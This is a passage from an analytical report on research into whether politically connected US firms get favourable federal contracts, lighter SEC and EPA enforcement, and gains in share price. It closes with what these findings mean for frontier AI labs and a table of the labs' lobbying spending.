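Political control over the agency seems to make a bigger difference. In executive departments, where the president's appointees have the most influence, the effect of donations of $2.9 million or more to the president's party was about a third of a standard deviation greater than in more independent agencies. Few firms' employees give that much. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent cutoff for statistical significance. An analysis using exact donation amounts instead of broad categories gave a clearer result in the same direction.

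Fazekas and colleagues also compared contracts above and below $12.5 million, the value above which a senior official, usually a political appointee, has to approve any decision to skip open competition. Firms that want to avoid scrutiny should prefer contracts just below the limit. But contracts won by donors clustered just above it, while those won by other firms did not. This makes sense if appointees were helping donors. The index also fell by 0.09 standard deviations above the limit for firms that hadn't donated, but barely moved for donors. This second result is weak because the estimate for donors is very imprecise.

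Donors may differ from other firms in ways the comparisons miss, perhaps because they sell more specialized products. The results held when Fazekas and colleagues left out defense agencies, and again when they left out services and research. Specialized products would be a particular problem in applying the index to AI, because so few companies build frontier models that a purchase from any of them could trigger several of the warning signs without any favoritism. The donation data also leave out money given to Super PACs.

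### What oversight changes

Baránek and Titl found no extra cost on contracts partly funded by the European Union, which received additional checks from a higher level of government. This suggests that oversight can prevent favoritism, although projects that qualify for EU money may also differ in other ways.

The 2009 US stimulus was the opposite situation, because the government spent a great deal of money with little oversight. Firms could not have foreseen the program when they donated in the 2008 campaign. In their 2016 draft, Brogaard and colleagues found that connected firms were 4.7 percent more likely to win stimulus contracts without built-in monitoring or incentives. Among ordinary contracts, connected firms were 2.1 percent more likely to win ones with weaker monitoring and 1.6 percent more likely to win ones with weaker incentives.

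Officials may also become more careful when they merely expect oversight. In *Electoral Turnover and Government Efficiency*, Lee (2023) used daily prices from election betting markets to track the chance that the president's party would lose control of Congress. When that chance rose by 22 percentage points, agencies became about 4 percent more likely to award contracts competitively. Lee found no such effect before the 2014 midterms, when the opposition already held part of Congress and could investigate.

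Lee also found that the contracts became cheaper, but measured this partly by their value at signing. If some firms bid low and renegotiate later, the savings could be smaller than they look.

### Defense contractors with lower profits

*Political Connections of the Boards of Directors and Defense Contractors' Excessive Profits* (Wang, 2013) found that connected firms earned lower profits than unconnected ones, although easier contract terms might be expected to raise profits. Wang studied 96 listed companies among the Pentagon's 500 largest suppliers in 2008. A company counted as connected if any of its directors had worked for the federal government or served in the military, and 77 of the 96 had such a director.

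Wang compared each company's annual return on assets from 2007 to 2009 with that of a similar-sized company in the same industry that was not on the list of major defense suppliers. The difference, or "excess" profit, averaged 1 percent of assets at connected companies and 4 percent at unconnected ones. The gap remained after Wang controlled for company size, industry concentration and whether the chief executive also chaired the board. Wang suggests that directors with government experience keep companies from pursuing profits in ways that could break the rules.

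The statistical evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the unconnected group's 54 yearly observations come from only about 19 companies. The gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, based on the averages and spreads that Wang reports, which is just above the usual threshold of about 2. That calculation treats each year as independent evidence, but Wang recorded board connections only in 2008, and a company's profits are similar from one year to the next. Counting each company once reduces the figure to about 1.3, which could easily be chance. This check is rough because it uses Wang's rounded averages and leaves out the controls.

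Most of the profits also came from other business. Defense contracts made up only 8.5 percent of sales at the unconnected companies, compared with 21.6 percent at the connected ones. The average unconnected company had $13.5 billion in assets and about $1.9 billion in defense sales. An excess profit of 4 percent of assets would be about $540 million. For defense contracts to explain all of it, the company would have to earn 28 cents more profit on each dollar of defense sales than on its other sales. Wang reports that the findings also held among companies with at least a quarter of their sales in defense, but very few of the unconnected companies can have reached that share.

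Even if connected contractors earn less, the government may be overpaying them. Marsh, the connected firm in the example, charged the agency $1 million more than Lowell would have, but its costs were also higher, so it made the same profit.

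## Do politically connected firms face less enforcement?

In the United States, politically connected firms usually get lighter penalties, and most studies find that regulators bring fewer cases against them. The evidence on earlier stages of enforcement is mixed. In one study, connected firms got more questions from their regulator than similar firms without connections. The penalty stage matters a great deal for AI labs, because a law requiring them to keep their safety promises will do little if they can expect only a token fine.

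Most of the research concerns the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what listed companies tell investors. *The Liberal Tilt of Financial Regulators* (Chen, Kalmenovitz and Sosyura, 2026) describes how SEC cases proceed. A tip or a critical report prompts the staff to open an informal inquiry, which they usually close or escalate within two months. A formal investigation, in which they can demand documents and sworn testimony, takes about another year. If the staff think charges are justified, they let the accused respond, and then the SEC's five politically appointed commissioners vote on whether to bring them. About nine in ten cases end in a settlement that the staff negotiate. The law sets maximum penalties but no formula for calculating them, so officials have a lot of discretion.

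### More questions for connected firms

A separate division of the SEC reads companies' annual reports, and a 2002 law requires it to review every listed company at least once every three years. If something looks wrong or unclear, the staff send a comment letter that the company must answer. The exchange may end with a clarification or corrected accounts. In a few cases, the reviewers refer the company to the enforcement division.

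*Is the SEC captured?* (Heese, Khan and Ramanna, 2017) studied 5,848 companies from 2005 to 2012 and found that the SEC sent more comment letters to politically connected companies, the opposite of what would be expected if it were protecting them. Companies whose PACs donated to candidates had a 38.5 percent chance of getting a letter in a given year, compared with 33.7 percent for similar companies that didn't donate. Companies that lobbied had a 35.7 percent chance, compared with 32.5 percent for similar companies that didn't. The letters to connected companies also raised more issues, took more rounds to resolve and more often involved a senior official. Companies that lobbied the SEC itself were even more likely to get a letter.

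These percentages come from a small part of the data. Heese and colleagues found a close match for only 768 of the 4,301 yearly observations of donors, probably because few companies as large as the biggest donors stay out of politics. But the result also held in the full sample, where they adjusted for size, past accounting errors and many other traits.

### Who gets investigated

Pandey's *Partisan Regulatory Actions* summarizes a study of more than 2,100 large listed companies and 2,200 SEC investigations between 2001 and 2021. Companies usually donate to both parties, so Pandey and his co-authors used the chief executive's personal donations to decide which party a company leaned toward. They called a company misaligned in years when the other party held a majority of the SEC's five seats. Misaligned companies were 0.8 to 1 percentage point more likely to be investigated. A full point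 is 16 percent of the average rate, which implies that the SEC investigates about 6 in 100 of these companies each year.

But misaligned companies were no more likely to face charges. Suppose the SEC investigates 62 of 1,000 aligned companies and 72 of 1,000 misaligned ones, and charges 20 from each group. Then 32 percent of the investigations of aligned companies lead to charges, and 28 percent of those of misaligned ones. The ten extra investigations produce no extra charges, which suggests the SEC opened them on weaker grounds.

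This study measures political agreement rather than ties to people in power. Control of the SEC changed several times during the period, and the same company could be aligned in some years and misaligned in others, so a fixed trait such as size can't easily explain the pattern. The effect on investigations was strong even though career staff, not political appointees, open them. Pandey thinks the staff are responding to the commissioners above them, and reports that lawyers in offices with more partisan enforcement were more likely to be promoted.

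Ties to members of Congress did not protect firms from investigation by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement*, Heitz, Wang and Wang (2021) looked at close congressional elections from 1980 to 2010 and calculated what share of the candidates each company backed had won. Companies whose candidates won more often faced about as many Clean Air Act investigations as companies whose candidates won less often, and emitted about as much regulated pollution.

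Firms under investigation also tend to be more active in politics. Steel finds in *Lobbying Against Enforcement* that about half of SEC investigations involve firms that lobby, and about a quarter involve firms with active PACs. Both figures are more than double the rates among firms in general, partly because an investigation leads firms to raise their lobbying spending by about 32 percent.

Questionable accounts might also explain the link between political spending and comment letters, since a company that has them has more reason to lobby. To check this, Heese and colleagues predicted each company's political spending, first from the spending of similar-sized companies in its industry and then from voter turnout in its state. The link held in both tests. The industry test is weaker, because companies in the same industry may share accounting problems as well as political habits.

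### From investigation to charges

*Political connections and SEC enforcement* (Correia, 2014) found that firms with long-term political connections were less likely to face SEC enforcement actions. Steel's results make this more convincing, because if firms in trouble spend more on politics, the biggest spenders should face more enforcement, not less.

Correia examined more than 7,300 corrections that companies made to their financial statements between 1996 and 2006, according to International Business Times. Such corrections often trigger SEC action, so the study compares firms that had all given the SEC a reason to look at them. Firms that increased their PAC donations by $1 million over five years halved their chance of prosecution.

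That is a very large increase. Correia puts the average donor's contributions at $155,106 over five years, according to a passage quoted in reading notes by SmashStack (2017), an anonymous blogger. If each extra dollar reduced the chance of prosecution by the same proportion, a firm that gave the average amount would be only about 10 percent less likely to be prosecuted than one that gave nothing.

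Correia also found that donations had a stronger effect when they went to politicians who were well placed to pressure the SEC. This fits the favour view, though the politicians may not need to do anything. International Business Times quotes Correia's suggestion that a well-known relationship could be enough, because the SEC would expect to lose support in Congress, which sets its budget, if it brought a case against the firm. Lobbyists who had worked at the SEC were also more effective than others. They might have friends there, but they would also know how to present a client's case, so this result fits the information view too.

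Politically connected firms tend to be large, so the SEC may sometimes go easy on them because they employ many people rather than because they donate. Heese (2014), in *Government Preferences and SEC Enforcement*, examined whether the SEC's enforcement reflects voters' interest in protecting jobs.

Correia's result and the finding on comment letters can both be true, because different officials make the two decisions. The commissioners vote on enforcement actions but have no direct influence over comment letters. Political pressure on them could explain why connected firms face fewer charges, but not why those firms get more letters.

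Heese and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers treat political connections as a warning sign and get problems fixed early, leaving less to punish later. This probably doesn't explain all of Correia's result. The firms in that study had already published accounts that needed correcting, so an early review had not prevented the error. More than half of the study's period came before the 2002 law that required regular reviews. Early reviews could still matter if they led to some of the corrections, since an error that a firm fixes after a reviewer's letter may be less serious than one a whistleblower exposes.

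Heese and colleagues also consider whether the two divisions work together to help connected firms fix their problems quietly. They doubt it, because SEC officials describe much less coordination than this would take. A firm with that much influence could instead hire former SEC staff to check its accounts in private and avoid a letter that the public can read. Firms prone to fraud may also hide their political spending. Researchers would then count many of the firms that face charges as unconnected, and connections would seem to protect firms when they don't. Heese and colleagues leave this possibility for future research.

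Lambert (2019), in *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, found that US regulators were also 44.7 percent less likely to take enforcement action against banks that lobbied than against other banks. On the information view, this might be because lobbying banks were sounder and their lobbyists helped regulators see it. Lambert tested this explanation by looking at how the banks performed.

The results fit the favour view better. *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, Lambert's summary for the Cato Institute, reports that lobbying banks had a 12 percent higher risk of default and almost 50 percent lower returns on assets. They had expanded faster before the 2008 financial crisis and were left with bad loans after it. Weak banks may have started lobbying because they expected trouble, but then they should have faced more enforcement than other banks, and they faced less. Lambert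 accepts that information may have played some part.

### Lighter penalties

Political connections or a shared party usually help a company at the penalty stage, though in one study they helped executives at their company's expense. Correia found that connected firms paid lower penalties when the SEC did prosecute them. Pandey reports that politically misaligned firms paid more, especially when the commissioners were more partisan.

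Heitz and colleagues provide the best evidence that connections to politicians cause leniency, because they study close elections. Companies whose candidates won got fewer penalties and smaller fines than those whose candidates lost. The two groups emitted similar amounts of pollution, so cleaner factories are unlikely to explain the difference. The effect was stronger when the politician had more power over the EPA, and when the company mattered more to the politician, for example because it was headquartered in the politician's state.

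The size of this effect is uncertain. Heitz and colleagues report that total penalties fell by about 4.4 percent for a typical-sized rise (one standard deviation) in the share of a company's candidates who won. But their averages imply that companies had no penalty in at least 88 percent of the yearly observations, so the 4.4 percent combines a lower chance of any penalty with smaller penalties, and it depends on how the statistical method handles the zeros. The estimate for total penalties is only just statistically significant, although the one for federal penalties is much clearer.

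Political donations may protect executives as well as companies. Fulmer, Knill and Yu (2023), in *Negation of Sanctions*, studied executives accused of fraud and added up what each executive and the company's PAC had donated while the fraud was going on. An extra $10,000 a year was associated with:

- a fine smaller by 1.88 percent of the executive's annual pay, or about $60,000 for the average executive, who earned $3.2 million
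- a ban from running listed companies that was 53 days shorter
- a 2.67 percent lower probability of a criminal investigation
- 89 fewer days in prison and 97 fewer on probation, for executives who faced criminal prosecution

Donations this small probably did not buy such large benefits on their own, so they may again be a sign of a closer relationship. Fulmer and colleagues also considered whether officials were lenient because the executives had otherwise served shareholders well, or because their companies usually followed the rules, but neither possibility fully explained the gap.

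When donations were associated with lighter penalties for executives, the penalties for their companies rose, so shareholders paid for some of the executives' protection. The executives were also more likely to keep their jobs, and their companies did worse for up to five years after the case ended. Research described by the Beedie School of Business similarly found that when the SEC prosecuted a company, chief executives who had donated more of their own money were less likely to face prosecution themselves.

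### The politics of the lawyer on the case

An executive's treatment also depends on the political views of the SEC lawyer who runs the case. Chen and colleagues collected career records for 4,500 SEC lawyers from 1996 to 2023 and used voter files and donations to identify their party. Among the lawyers, Democrats outnumbered Republicans four to one and were the majority under presidents of both parties. Of the people the SEC accused, 58 percent were Republicans.

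When the supervising lawyer and the defendant belonged to opposing parties, the case was 3 percentage points less likely to end in dismissal and 7 points more likely to end in a financial penalty. The defendant was also 9 to 14 points more likely to be banned from the industry or from executive jobs. Financial penalties were $10.7 million higher, or 42 percent of the average.

Chen and colleagues found little sign that Republican executives had committed worse offenses or that the SEC had given the worst cases to particular lawyers. The SEC assigned cases by location, expertise and workload, and once the researchers accounted for these factors, it paired executives with lawyers from the opposing party about as often as chance would predict. Share prices fell by similar amounts in mismatched and other cases when the misconduct first became public, before the SEC had assigned a lawyer, so investors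 did not think the mismatched cases were more serious. The results held when the researchers compared the same lawyer's treatment of different defendants. Unmeasured differences between cases would have to matter at least 2.9 times as much as the measured ones to explain the results away.

Chen and colleagues think the bias could be unintentional. Two people who see the world differently may read the same email differently and find it harder to agree on a settlement. Either way, an executive with friends in the administration may still face a tough lawyer. The average SEC lawyer stays for 12 years, much longer than most commissioners. Pandey's results suggest that staff also adjust to the party in charge, so a Republican executive might benefit from having a Republican president even if the SEC lawyer disagrees with them.

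The table shows which stages each study covers. A blank cell means that the study did not measure that stage or that its result for that stage is not included above.

| Study | Political advantage | Reviews and investigations | Charges | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heese and colleagues | Company donates or lobbies | More comment letters | | |
| Pandey | Chief executive shares the commissioners' party | Fewer investigations | No difference | Lighter |
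| Correia | Company donates or lobbies | | Fewer | Lighter |
| Lambert | Bank lobbies | | 44.7% less likely | |
| Heitz and colleagues | Company's candidates win close races | No difference | | Fewer and smaller |
| Fulmer and colleagues | Executive and company donate | Criminal investigation less likely | | Lighter for the executive, heavier for the company |
| Chen and colleagues | Defendant shares the lawyer's party | | Dismissal more likely | Lighter |

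### 166 corporations and a missing comparison

None of these studies covers President Trump's second term, when federal agencies dropped many cases inherited from the Biden administration. The most detailed count is in *Canceled Corporate Enforcement*, published in January 2026 by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that campaigns for tougher regulation of corporations. The group counted 159 enforcement actions against 166 corporations that agencies had canceled or frozen in the first year of Trump's second term. It found that 55 of the corporations, or one third, had ties to the Trump administration, including Meta and SpaceX.

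Of the 55 corporations, 31 had donated to Trump's inauguration or to the new White House ballroom, and 17 had ties through people who had moved between the company and the administration. Twelve had hired lobbyists close to the administration, 10 had dealings with Trump's private businesses, and 9 had supported his campaign, directly or through their executives. Some had several kinds of tie.

The one-third figure doesn't show whether ties helped, because Public Citizen doesn't report how many corporations with ties had their cases continue. Suppose agencies went ahead with cases against another 300 corporations, an invented number that lets us compare the chance of relief (a canceled or frozen case) for corporations with and without ties.

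| Share with ties among the 300 whose cases continued | Chance of relief with ties | Chance of relief without ties |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (30 corporations) | 55 of 85, or 65% | 111 of 381, or 29% |
| One third (100 corporations) | 55 of 155, or 35% | 111 of 311, or 36% |
| 50% (150 corporations) | 55 of 205, or 27% | 111 of 261, or 43% |

In the first case, corporations with ties were more than twice as likely to get relief. In the second, ties made almost no difference, and in the third, corporations with ties were less likely to get it. Replacing 300 with another number would change the percentages but not which group did better. Corporations with ties did better only if fewer than a third of those whose cases continued had ties.

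The true share could be high. Public Citizen's tracker covers many of the largest American corporations, which often donate to inaugurations and hire well-connected lobbyists. Its definition of a tie is also broad. It counts the betting company Polymarket because its chief executive was invited to a White House summit, and the finance app EarnIn because a Trump ally co-founded a firm that invested in it. A fair comparison would require an equally thorough search for ties among the corporations whose cases continued.

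Some entries are doubtful for other reasons. The founder of the trading firm Cumberland DRW bought $100 million of shares in Trump's media company a month after the SEC dropped its case. The purchase might have been a reward, but it isn't evidence that the firm had a tie when the SEC made its decision. Cognizant, a technology services company, is also on the list, but the Justice Department had already declined to prosecute the company in 2019, and the case it dropped under Trump was against executives (Claypool 2026, *Canceled Corporate Enforcement*, the version of the report that names its author).

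The administration also stopped whole classes of cases for stated policy reasons. In February 2025, Trump paused enforcement of the law against bribing foreign officials, arguing that it put American businesses at a disadvantage. The administration froze every investigation and case at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which protects customers of banks and lenders. It also ordered agencies to stop relying on disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if unintended. The CFPB and foreign bribery cases make up 60 of the 159 actions.

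A blanket policy helps corporations with or without political ties, so Pfizer and Toyota might have escaped their foreign bribery investigations even if neither had donated to the inauguration. A better test would compare corporations facing the same kind of case at the same agency, though it could still miss favouritism toward a whole industry. Cryptocurrency cases account for 22 of the 159 actions, and several crypto companies gave $1 million or more to the inauguration. If those donations helped persuade the administration to drop crypto cases in general, crypto companies that gave nothing would have benefited too.

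Public Citizen also estimates that at least 18 corporations avoided $3.1 billion in penalties, but two cases account for 79 percent of that total. In the larger one, the SEC settled for $125 million after seeking $1.95 billion from the crypto company Ripple, which had given $4.9 million to Trump's inauguration. In the other, Trump pardoned Trevor Milton, the founder of the truck maker Nikola, after his conviction for fraud. Prosecutors had asked for $660 million in restitution. Milton and his wife had donated more than $1.8 million to Trump's campaign effort, according to Public Citizen.

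The Milton case is better evidence of individual treatment than the CFPB freeze, because a policy of dropping a whole class of cases can't explain a pardon for one person. But it doesn't show that the donation was the reason for the pardon, and some donors on the list fared less well. A subsidiary of the meat company JBS made the largest donation to the inauguration, $5 million. The Justice Department reportedly closed its investigations of meatpackers, but the administration later called for new ones. Oak View Group, which manages arenas, gave $250,000. Trump's Justice Department indicted its chief executive for alleged bid rigging, though Trump later pardoned him.

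## How strong is the evidence that connections cause favours?

The evidence is fairly strong for ties to the people who run a government and weak for a donation to a single legislator. Most of the doubt comes from research on share prices. If a new ally in office brings a firm more contracts and more lenient regulators, investors should value the firm more highly once that ally wins, but in the largest study of American elections they did not.

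### No gain from a narrow win

*Quid Pro Quo?* (Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch, 2020) makes the best case against the positive findings. It covers nearly 150,000 donations from the PACs of more than 2,800 corporations to candidates for Congress, governor and state legislatures, in 18,744 races between 1980 and 2010. Larger and more successful firms tend to back winners, as Spenkuch explains in Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017), so the study compared only firms that had given to one of the two candidates in races that ended within five percent of a tie.

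Suppose a firm's tie to a candidate would be worth $2 million if the candidate won, and investors think the race is even. The firm's market value already includes $1 million for the tie. It should rise by $1 million after a win and fall by $1 million after a defeat, so the gap between the two outcomes equals the full value of the tie.

Fowler and colleagues found almost no gap. A win raised a firm's value by 0.05 percent on average, which could easily be chance. In their summary for the Cato Institute, they say they can rule out an effect above 0.3 percent. The median firm was worth about $1 billion, so for that firm the limit is $3 million per additional winner.

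Favours within that limit could still matter a great deal to the donor. The median firm donated only $3,750 in an election cycle, spread over several races, so a gain of $3 million would be 800 times everything it gave. Effects as large as those in the contract studies could also go unnoticed in share prices. Brogaard and colleagues found in their 2015 draft that each new ally made a firm's contracts 6.7 percent larger. If a $1 billion firm had $100 million a year in federal contracts and kept ten cents of each extra dollar, it would earn about $1.3 million more over a two-year House term, or 0.13 percent of its value. The share-price result is therefore compatible with the contract studies, but it counts heavily against the popular idea that a PAC donation to one politician routinely transforms a company's fortunes.

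Fowler and colleagues also looked for effects in cases where larger ones seemed likely. They found none when they looked only at governors' races, Senate races, larger firms or smaller firms. They also found none in elections after *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that let companies spend without limit on independent election advertising. The estimates from these smaller samples are less precise, though, and the data include just one election year after the ruling.

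Comparing only close races may miss favours. Spenkuch points out that the chair of the House committee that writes tax law wins easily and so never enters the comparison. As a further check, the three researchers used odds from InTrade, an online betting market, for 119 Senate races from 2004 to 2010. A firm's shares did not rise significantly when its candidate's odds improved. This check adds races that were uncertain for a while but did not end close, though it still leaves out the safest incumbents because their odds barely move.

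For a donation to raise a firm's value, it has to buy access, the access has to change what the politician does, and that change has to lead to policy that helps the firm. *No PAC Money Quid Pro Quo* (Public Affairs Council, 2021), a summary for people who work in government relations, quotes Fowler and colleagues on these steps. *Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey, 2013) describes a case where the last step failed. John Thune had lobbied for the railroad DM&E, which donated to his campaign, before he narrowly won a Senate seat in 2004. In his first year he added a provision to a transport bill that let DM&E apply for nearly $2.5 billion in federal funding. Another government body then rejected the application because it posed too great a risk to taxpayers.

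### Thirteen special elections

Akey nevertheless found a large effect with a similar design that used special elections, which fill a seat in Congress after a member dies or resigns. These elections usually fall on days with little other political news. On a general election day, control of Congress or the White House may also change, and a firm may win some allies and lose others. Over three to seven days around the close special elections, shares of firms that had backed the winner did 1.7 to 6.8 percent better than shares of firms that had backed the loser.

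The range comes from different statistical models, and Akey had no strong reason to prefer any one of them. The models' estimates averaged 3.4 percent, and Akey's published version (2015) gives 3 percent. For a $1 billion firm, 3 percent is $30 million, ten times the largest effect consistent with Fowler and colleagues' results.

The small number of elections in Akey's sample is a better explanation for the difference than the noise of a general election. The sample had 13 close elections, all but one for the House, with 97 firms and 258 donations. If one loser's donors were mostly oil companies and oil prices fell that week, all those firms would seem to have been hurt by losing a political connection. Thirteen elections are too few for such coincidences to cancel out reliably. Noise doesn't explain the difference because it makes an estimate less precise without pushing it toward zero,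 and Fowler and colleagues had enough races to rule out an effect of 3 percent despite the noise.

Akey took precautions against this. The gap remained without the elections that had the most extreme returns, and it did not appear in special elections that were not close. However, most of the gap came from a fall in the shares of firms that had backed the loser, which fits poorly with an even race, where the winner's backers should have gained about as much as the loser's backers lost.

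Close-election studies can also produce significant results that are hard to believe. One published article found that candidates who narrowly won elections for US governor lived 5 to 10 years longer than those who narrowly lost. A statistics blog post, *No, I don’t believe that claim based on regression discontinuity analysis that...* (2020), rejected the finding, partly because it defied common sense.

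In general elections, Akey found a smaller effect, a gain of 0.5 percent for a typical-sized rise (one standard deviation) in a firm's direct ties. If that rise represents several winning candidates, each one is worth much less, which would bring the result closer to Fowler and colleagues' limit. Some of the remaining difference may arise because a firm that funds a candidate in an off-season House race probably has an unusually strong interest in that seat.

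### When the rules on donations changed

Ansolabehere, Snyder and Ueda (2004), in *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Campaign Contributions*, studied changes in the law instead of election results. If donations bring firms large profits, banning them should lower donors' share prices. They followed about 450 of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American firms.

Their clearest test came on December 10, 2003, when the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to uphold a ban on "soft money", the unlimited donations that companies had been making to political parties. Ansolabehere and Snyder had advised opposite sides in the case and both had expected the challengers to win, so the ruling probably surprised investors too. If the donations had been buying favours, the ban should have hurt the donors' shares most. Instead, shares of firms that had given at least $250,000 did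 0.13 percent better than the market's movement would predict, while shares of firms that had given little or nothing did 0.42 percent worse.

This test, too, could have missed a modest benefit. The margin of error for the large donors is about 0.45 percentage points either way, so they may have lost as much as 0.3 percent of their value. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $30 million. These firms had given about $1.1 million each over four years, so even a very good return on that money would not have shown up.

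Earlier changes in the law produced similar results. Between 1971 and 1976, Congress, regulators and the courts created the system of corporate PACs. Ansolabehere and colleagues compared firms with and without PACs on 13 key dates, and the differences never exceeded about 0.2 percent. In California, limits on donations were introduced and then removed twice between 1988 and 1998. Shares of the state's banks and utilities moved noticeably in the expected direction on only one of those four dates.

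Investors may have thought that firms would find a way around the soft-money ban, though Ansolabehere and colleagues doubt this explanation. A ban also stops a donor's rivals from giving. If two telephone companies each donate to cancel out the other's influence, ending all donations hurts neither, even though either would have suffered by stopping alone.

Later studies of changes in the law have produced conflicting results. *Politics and Finance*, a survey of the field by Akey, Gupta and Lewellen (2025), lists four studies of how *Citizens United* affected politically active firms. One found gains, one found no clear effect and two found losses. Lobbying may be worth more than donations. After a 2007 law tightened the rules on lobbyists, shares of firms that lobbied heavily fell 0.7 percent over three days and 1.4 percent over 21 days, according to *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect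 the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby*. But a lot of other news can move share prices in 21 days.

| Study | Firm's tie | Event | Effect on firm value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fowler and colleagues | PAC donation | Narrow win or loss, 1980–2010 | 0.05%, possibly chance; no more than 0.3% |
| Akey | PAC donation | Narrow win or loss in 13 special elections | 3% |
| Fedaseyeu and Lvovskiy | PAC donation | Legislator's sudden death | Fall of 0.60% |
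| Do and colleagues | Director's social tie | Narrow win or loss for governor | 3.89% |
| Ansolabehere and colleagues | Large soft-money donations | Court upholds ban | No clear effect |

### Why the results might differ

A single donation is probably too weak a tie to reveal much. A PAC could give a federal candidate at most $10,000 per election cycle, so firms wanting more influence had to seek it elsewhere. Fremeth, Richter and Schaufele found in *Disguised Contributions to Political Campaigns* that firms at the legal ceiling spent an extra $549,000 per cycle on lobbying. Donors also matter for reasons besides their money. *Unobserved Contributions and Political Influence* found that the death of a top donor hurt a candidate's chances of winning and changed what elected candidates did in office, regardless of how much the donor had given that candidate.

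Most PAC donations may therefore not reflect a real relationship. If one donation in 20 reflects a connection worth 3 percent of the firm's value and the other 19 are worth nothing, the average is 0.15 percent, which is too small for Fowler and colleagues to detect. This explanation fits most of the evidence, though the researchers also found no effect when they looked only at firms with more connections.

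Presidents, governors and mayors, who run the agencies, probably matter more than single legislators. The 3.89 percent gain that Do and colleagues found came from ties to governors. In another paper, which Akey discusses, Do and co-authors found that firms with ties to narrow winners in federal races lost value. They suggested that a state politician who moves to Washington has less scope to help friends. In Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto's study, the Brazilian officials whose donors won many more contracts were mayors. Akey and colleagues also cite research that found a company's share price rose when its executives met the sitting president.

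Fowler and colleagues' null result for governors seems to conflict with this, but they measured donations, while Do and colleagues measured social ties, which are harder to buy. There is less evidence on unelected officials. *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (2025), a study of Japan, notes that relatively few researchers have linked ties with bureaucrats to firms' gains.

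A firm may also benefit from a threat it never carries out, as Chamon and Kaplan (2013) model in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*. For example, a company might offer a senator $5,000 for supporting a bill and hint that the senator's opponent will otherwise get $1 million. The senator agrees, and the public record shows only the $5,000 donation. If the company can threaten both candidates this way, it gets its bill whoever wins. Its share price should then not react to the election result, and a close-election study would find no effect.

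Threats are a poor explanation for results from before 2010, when limits on PAC donations made a $1 million threat hard to carry out in a federal race. Such a threat is far more credible now that companies can give unlimited sums to Super PACs. The explanation is also very hard to test, because a successful threat leaves no trace, but finding no trace is not evidence that threats work.

Academic journals may also prefer striking results. A study of 13 elections usually needs a large estimate to reach statistical significance. If the true effect were 0.5 percent and journals published only significant results, they would mostly publish studies whose estimates were too high by chance. In *Reusing Natural Experiments*, Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues re-examined two settings that finance researchers had used many times and concluded that many of the results were false positives. Neither setting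 was an election. In their 2025 survey, Akey and colleagues call political connections "generally valuable" and do not cite Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch, though they say they left out many excellent papers for lack of space.

But a journal did publish that null result, and another published a negative one. Aggarwal, Meschke and Wang (2012), in *Corporate Political Donations*, found that an extra $10,000 in donations was associated with annual returns that were 0.074 percentage points lower, and that donors tended to be firms with spare cash that managers could waste. Selective publication probably explains part of the gap between Akey's 3 percent and Fowler and colleagues' 0.05 percent. It is much less likely to explain the Brazilian results on contracts, which come from far larger samples.

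### What carries over to AI labs

AI labs have little in common with the median donor, which gave $3,750. There are only a few of them, they sell products that hardly anyone else can make, and they deal directly with the White House. Favours to them are also hard to detect from share prices, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private for most of their history, and a favour to Google DeepMind would barely move the value of its enormous parent company.

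The finding most likely to apply to frontier AI companies is that officials favour connected firms when they have a free choice, as they probably do when choosing between models as different as Claude and Gemini. The greater value of ties to political executives should also apply, because the president and presidential appointees control federal purchasing and most federal enforcement. Connected AI companies could also receive lighter penalties wherever the law lets officials decide the size of a fine.

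The gains measured in Brazilian towns and at the Pentagon do not show how large the effect would be for an AI lab, because they are averages over many firms, few of which resemble one.

Fowler and colleagues' null result is no better as a guide to the labs, because it comes from donations of a few thousand dollars, mostly to legislators, and some people in the AI industry spend far more. Bombardini and Trebbi (2025), in *The Political Power of Firms*, calculate that the average S&P 500 company spent about 0.05 percent of its revenue on donations, lobbying, politically motivated charity and other means of influence in 2015 and 2016. They put Elon Musk's spending on the 2024 election at about $288 million, or roughly 0.25 percent of the revenue of Tesla and SpaceX, and say that he gained unprecedented access afterwards. This is one case, and Musk was also a prominent adviser to the campaign,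 so the money may not have been the main reason for his access.

Nobody can yet judge how the scarcity of leading AI models changes dealings between labs and officials. Political ties matter less if an agency has to buy the best model whoever makes it. But the same need gives officials a reason to press a reluctant lab much harder than they would press a supplier of ordinary goods. It is also unclear whether a well-funded Super PAC makes officials more careful with a lab or more hostile to it.

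The effect on safety commitments is the least certain. Researchers have measured contracts, penalties and share prices, but none of these studies recorded whether a firm gave up one of its own policies to please its political allies, or whether its allies helped it keep one.

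## What political strategies have the AI labs chosen?

All the leading AI labs lobby in Washington, but they seek influence in different ways. Google, Meta and Microsoft (which builds its own models and sells OpenAI's) have large lobbying operations and have given money to projects President Trump cares about. OpenAI lobbies on a smaller scale, and its leaders donate as individuals. Anthropic argues publicly for regulation and funds a group that campaigns for it. xAI depends mostly on Elon Musk's own spending and his personal relationship with Trump.

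### Lobbying since 2025

Companies have to report their federal lobbying every quarter, so this is the easiest part of their strategies to compare.

| Company | Q1 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $8.0 million | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | about $3.7 million | $4.13 million | $5.3 million |
| Anthropic | $360,000 | $1.56 million | $1.97 million |
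| OpenAI | $560,000 | $1.02 million | $1.2 million |

Most of the first-quarter figures come from *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026), and most of the second-quarter figures come from *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (Issue One, 2026). Issue One, which campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, also reports that Microsoft spent about $3 million on lobbying in the second quarter. Some news reports give lower totals for Google, such as $3.57 million for that quarter, because Alphabet files through several subsidiaries.

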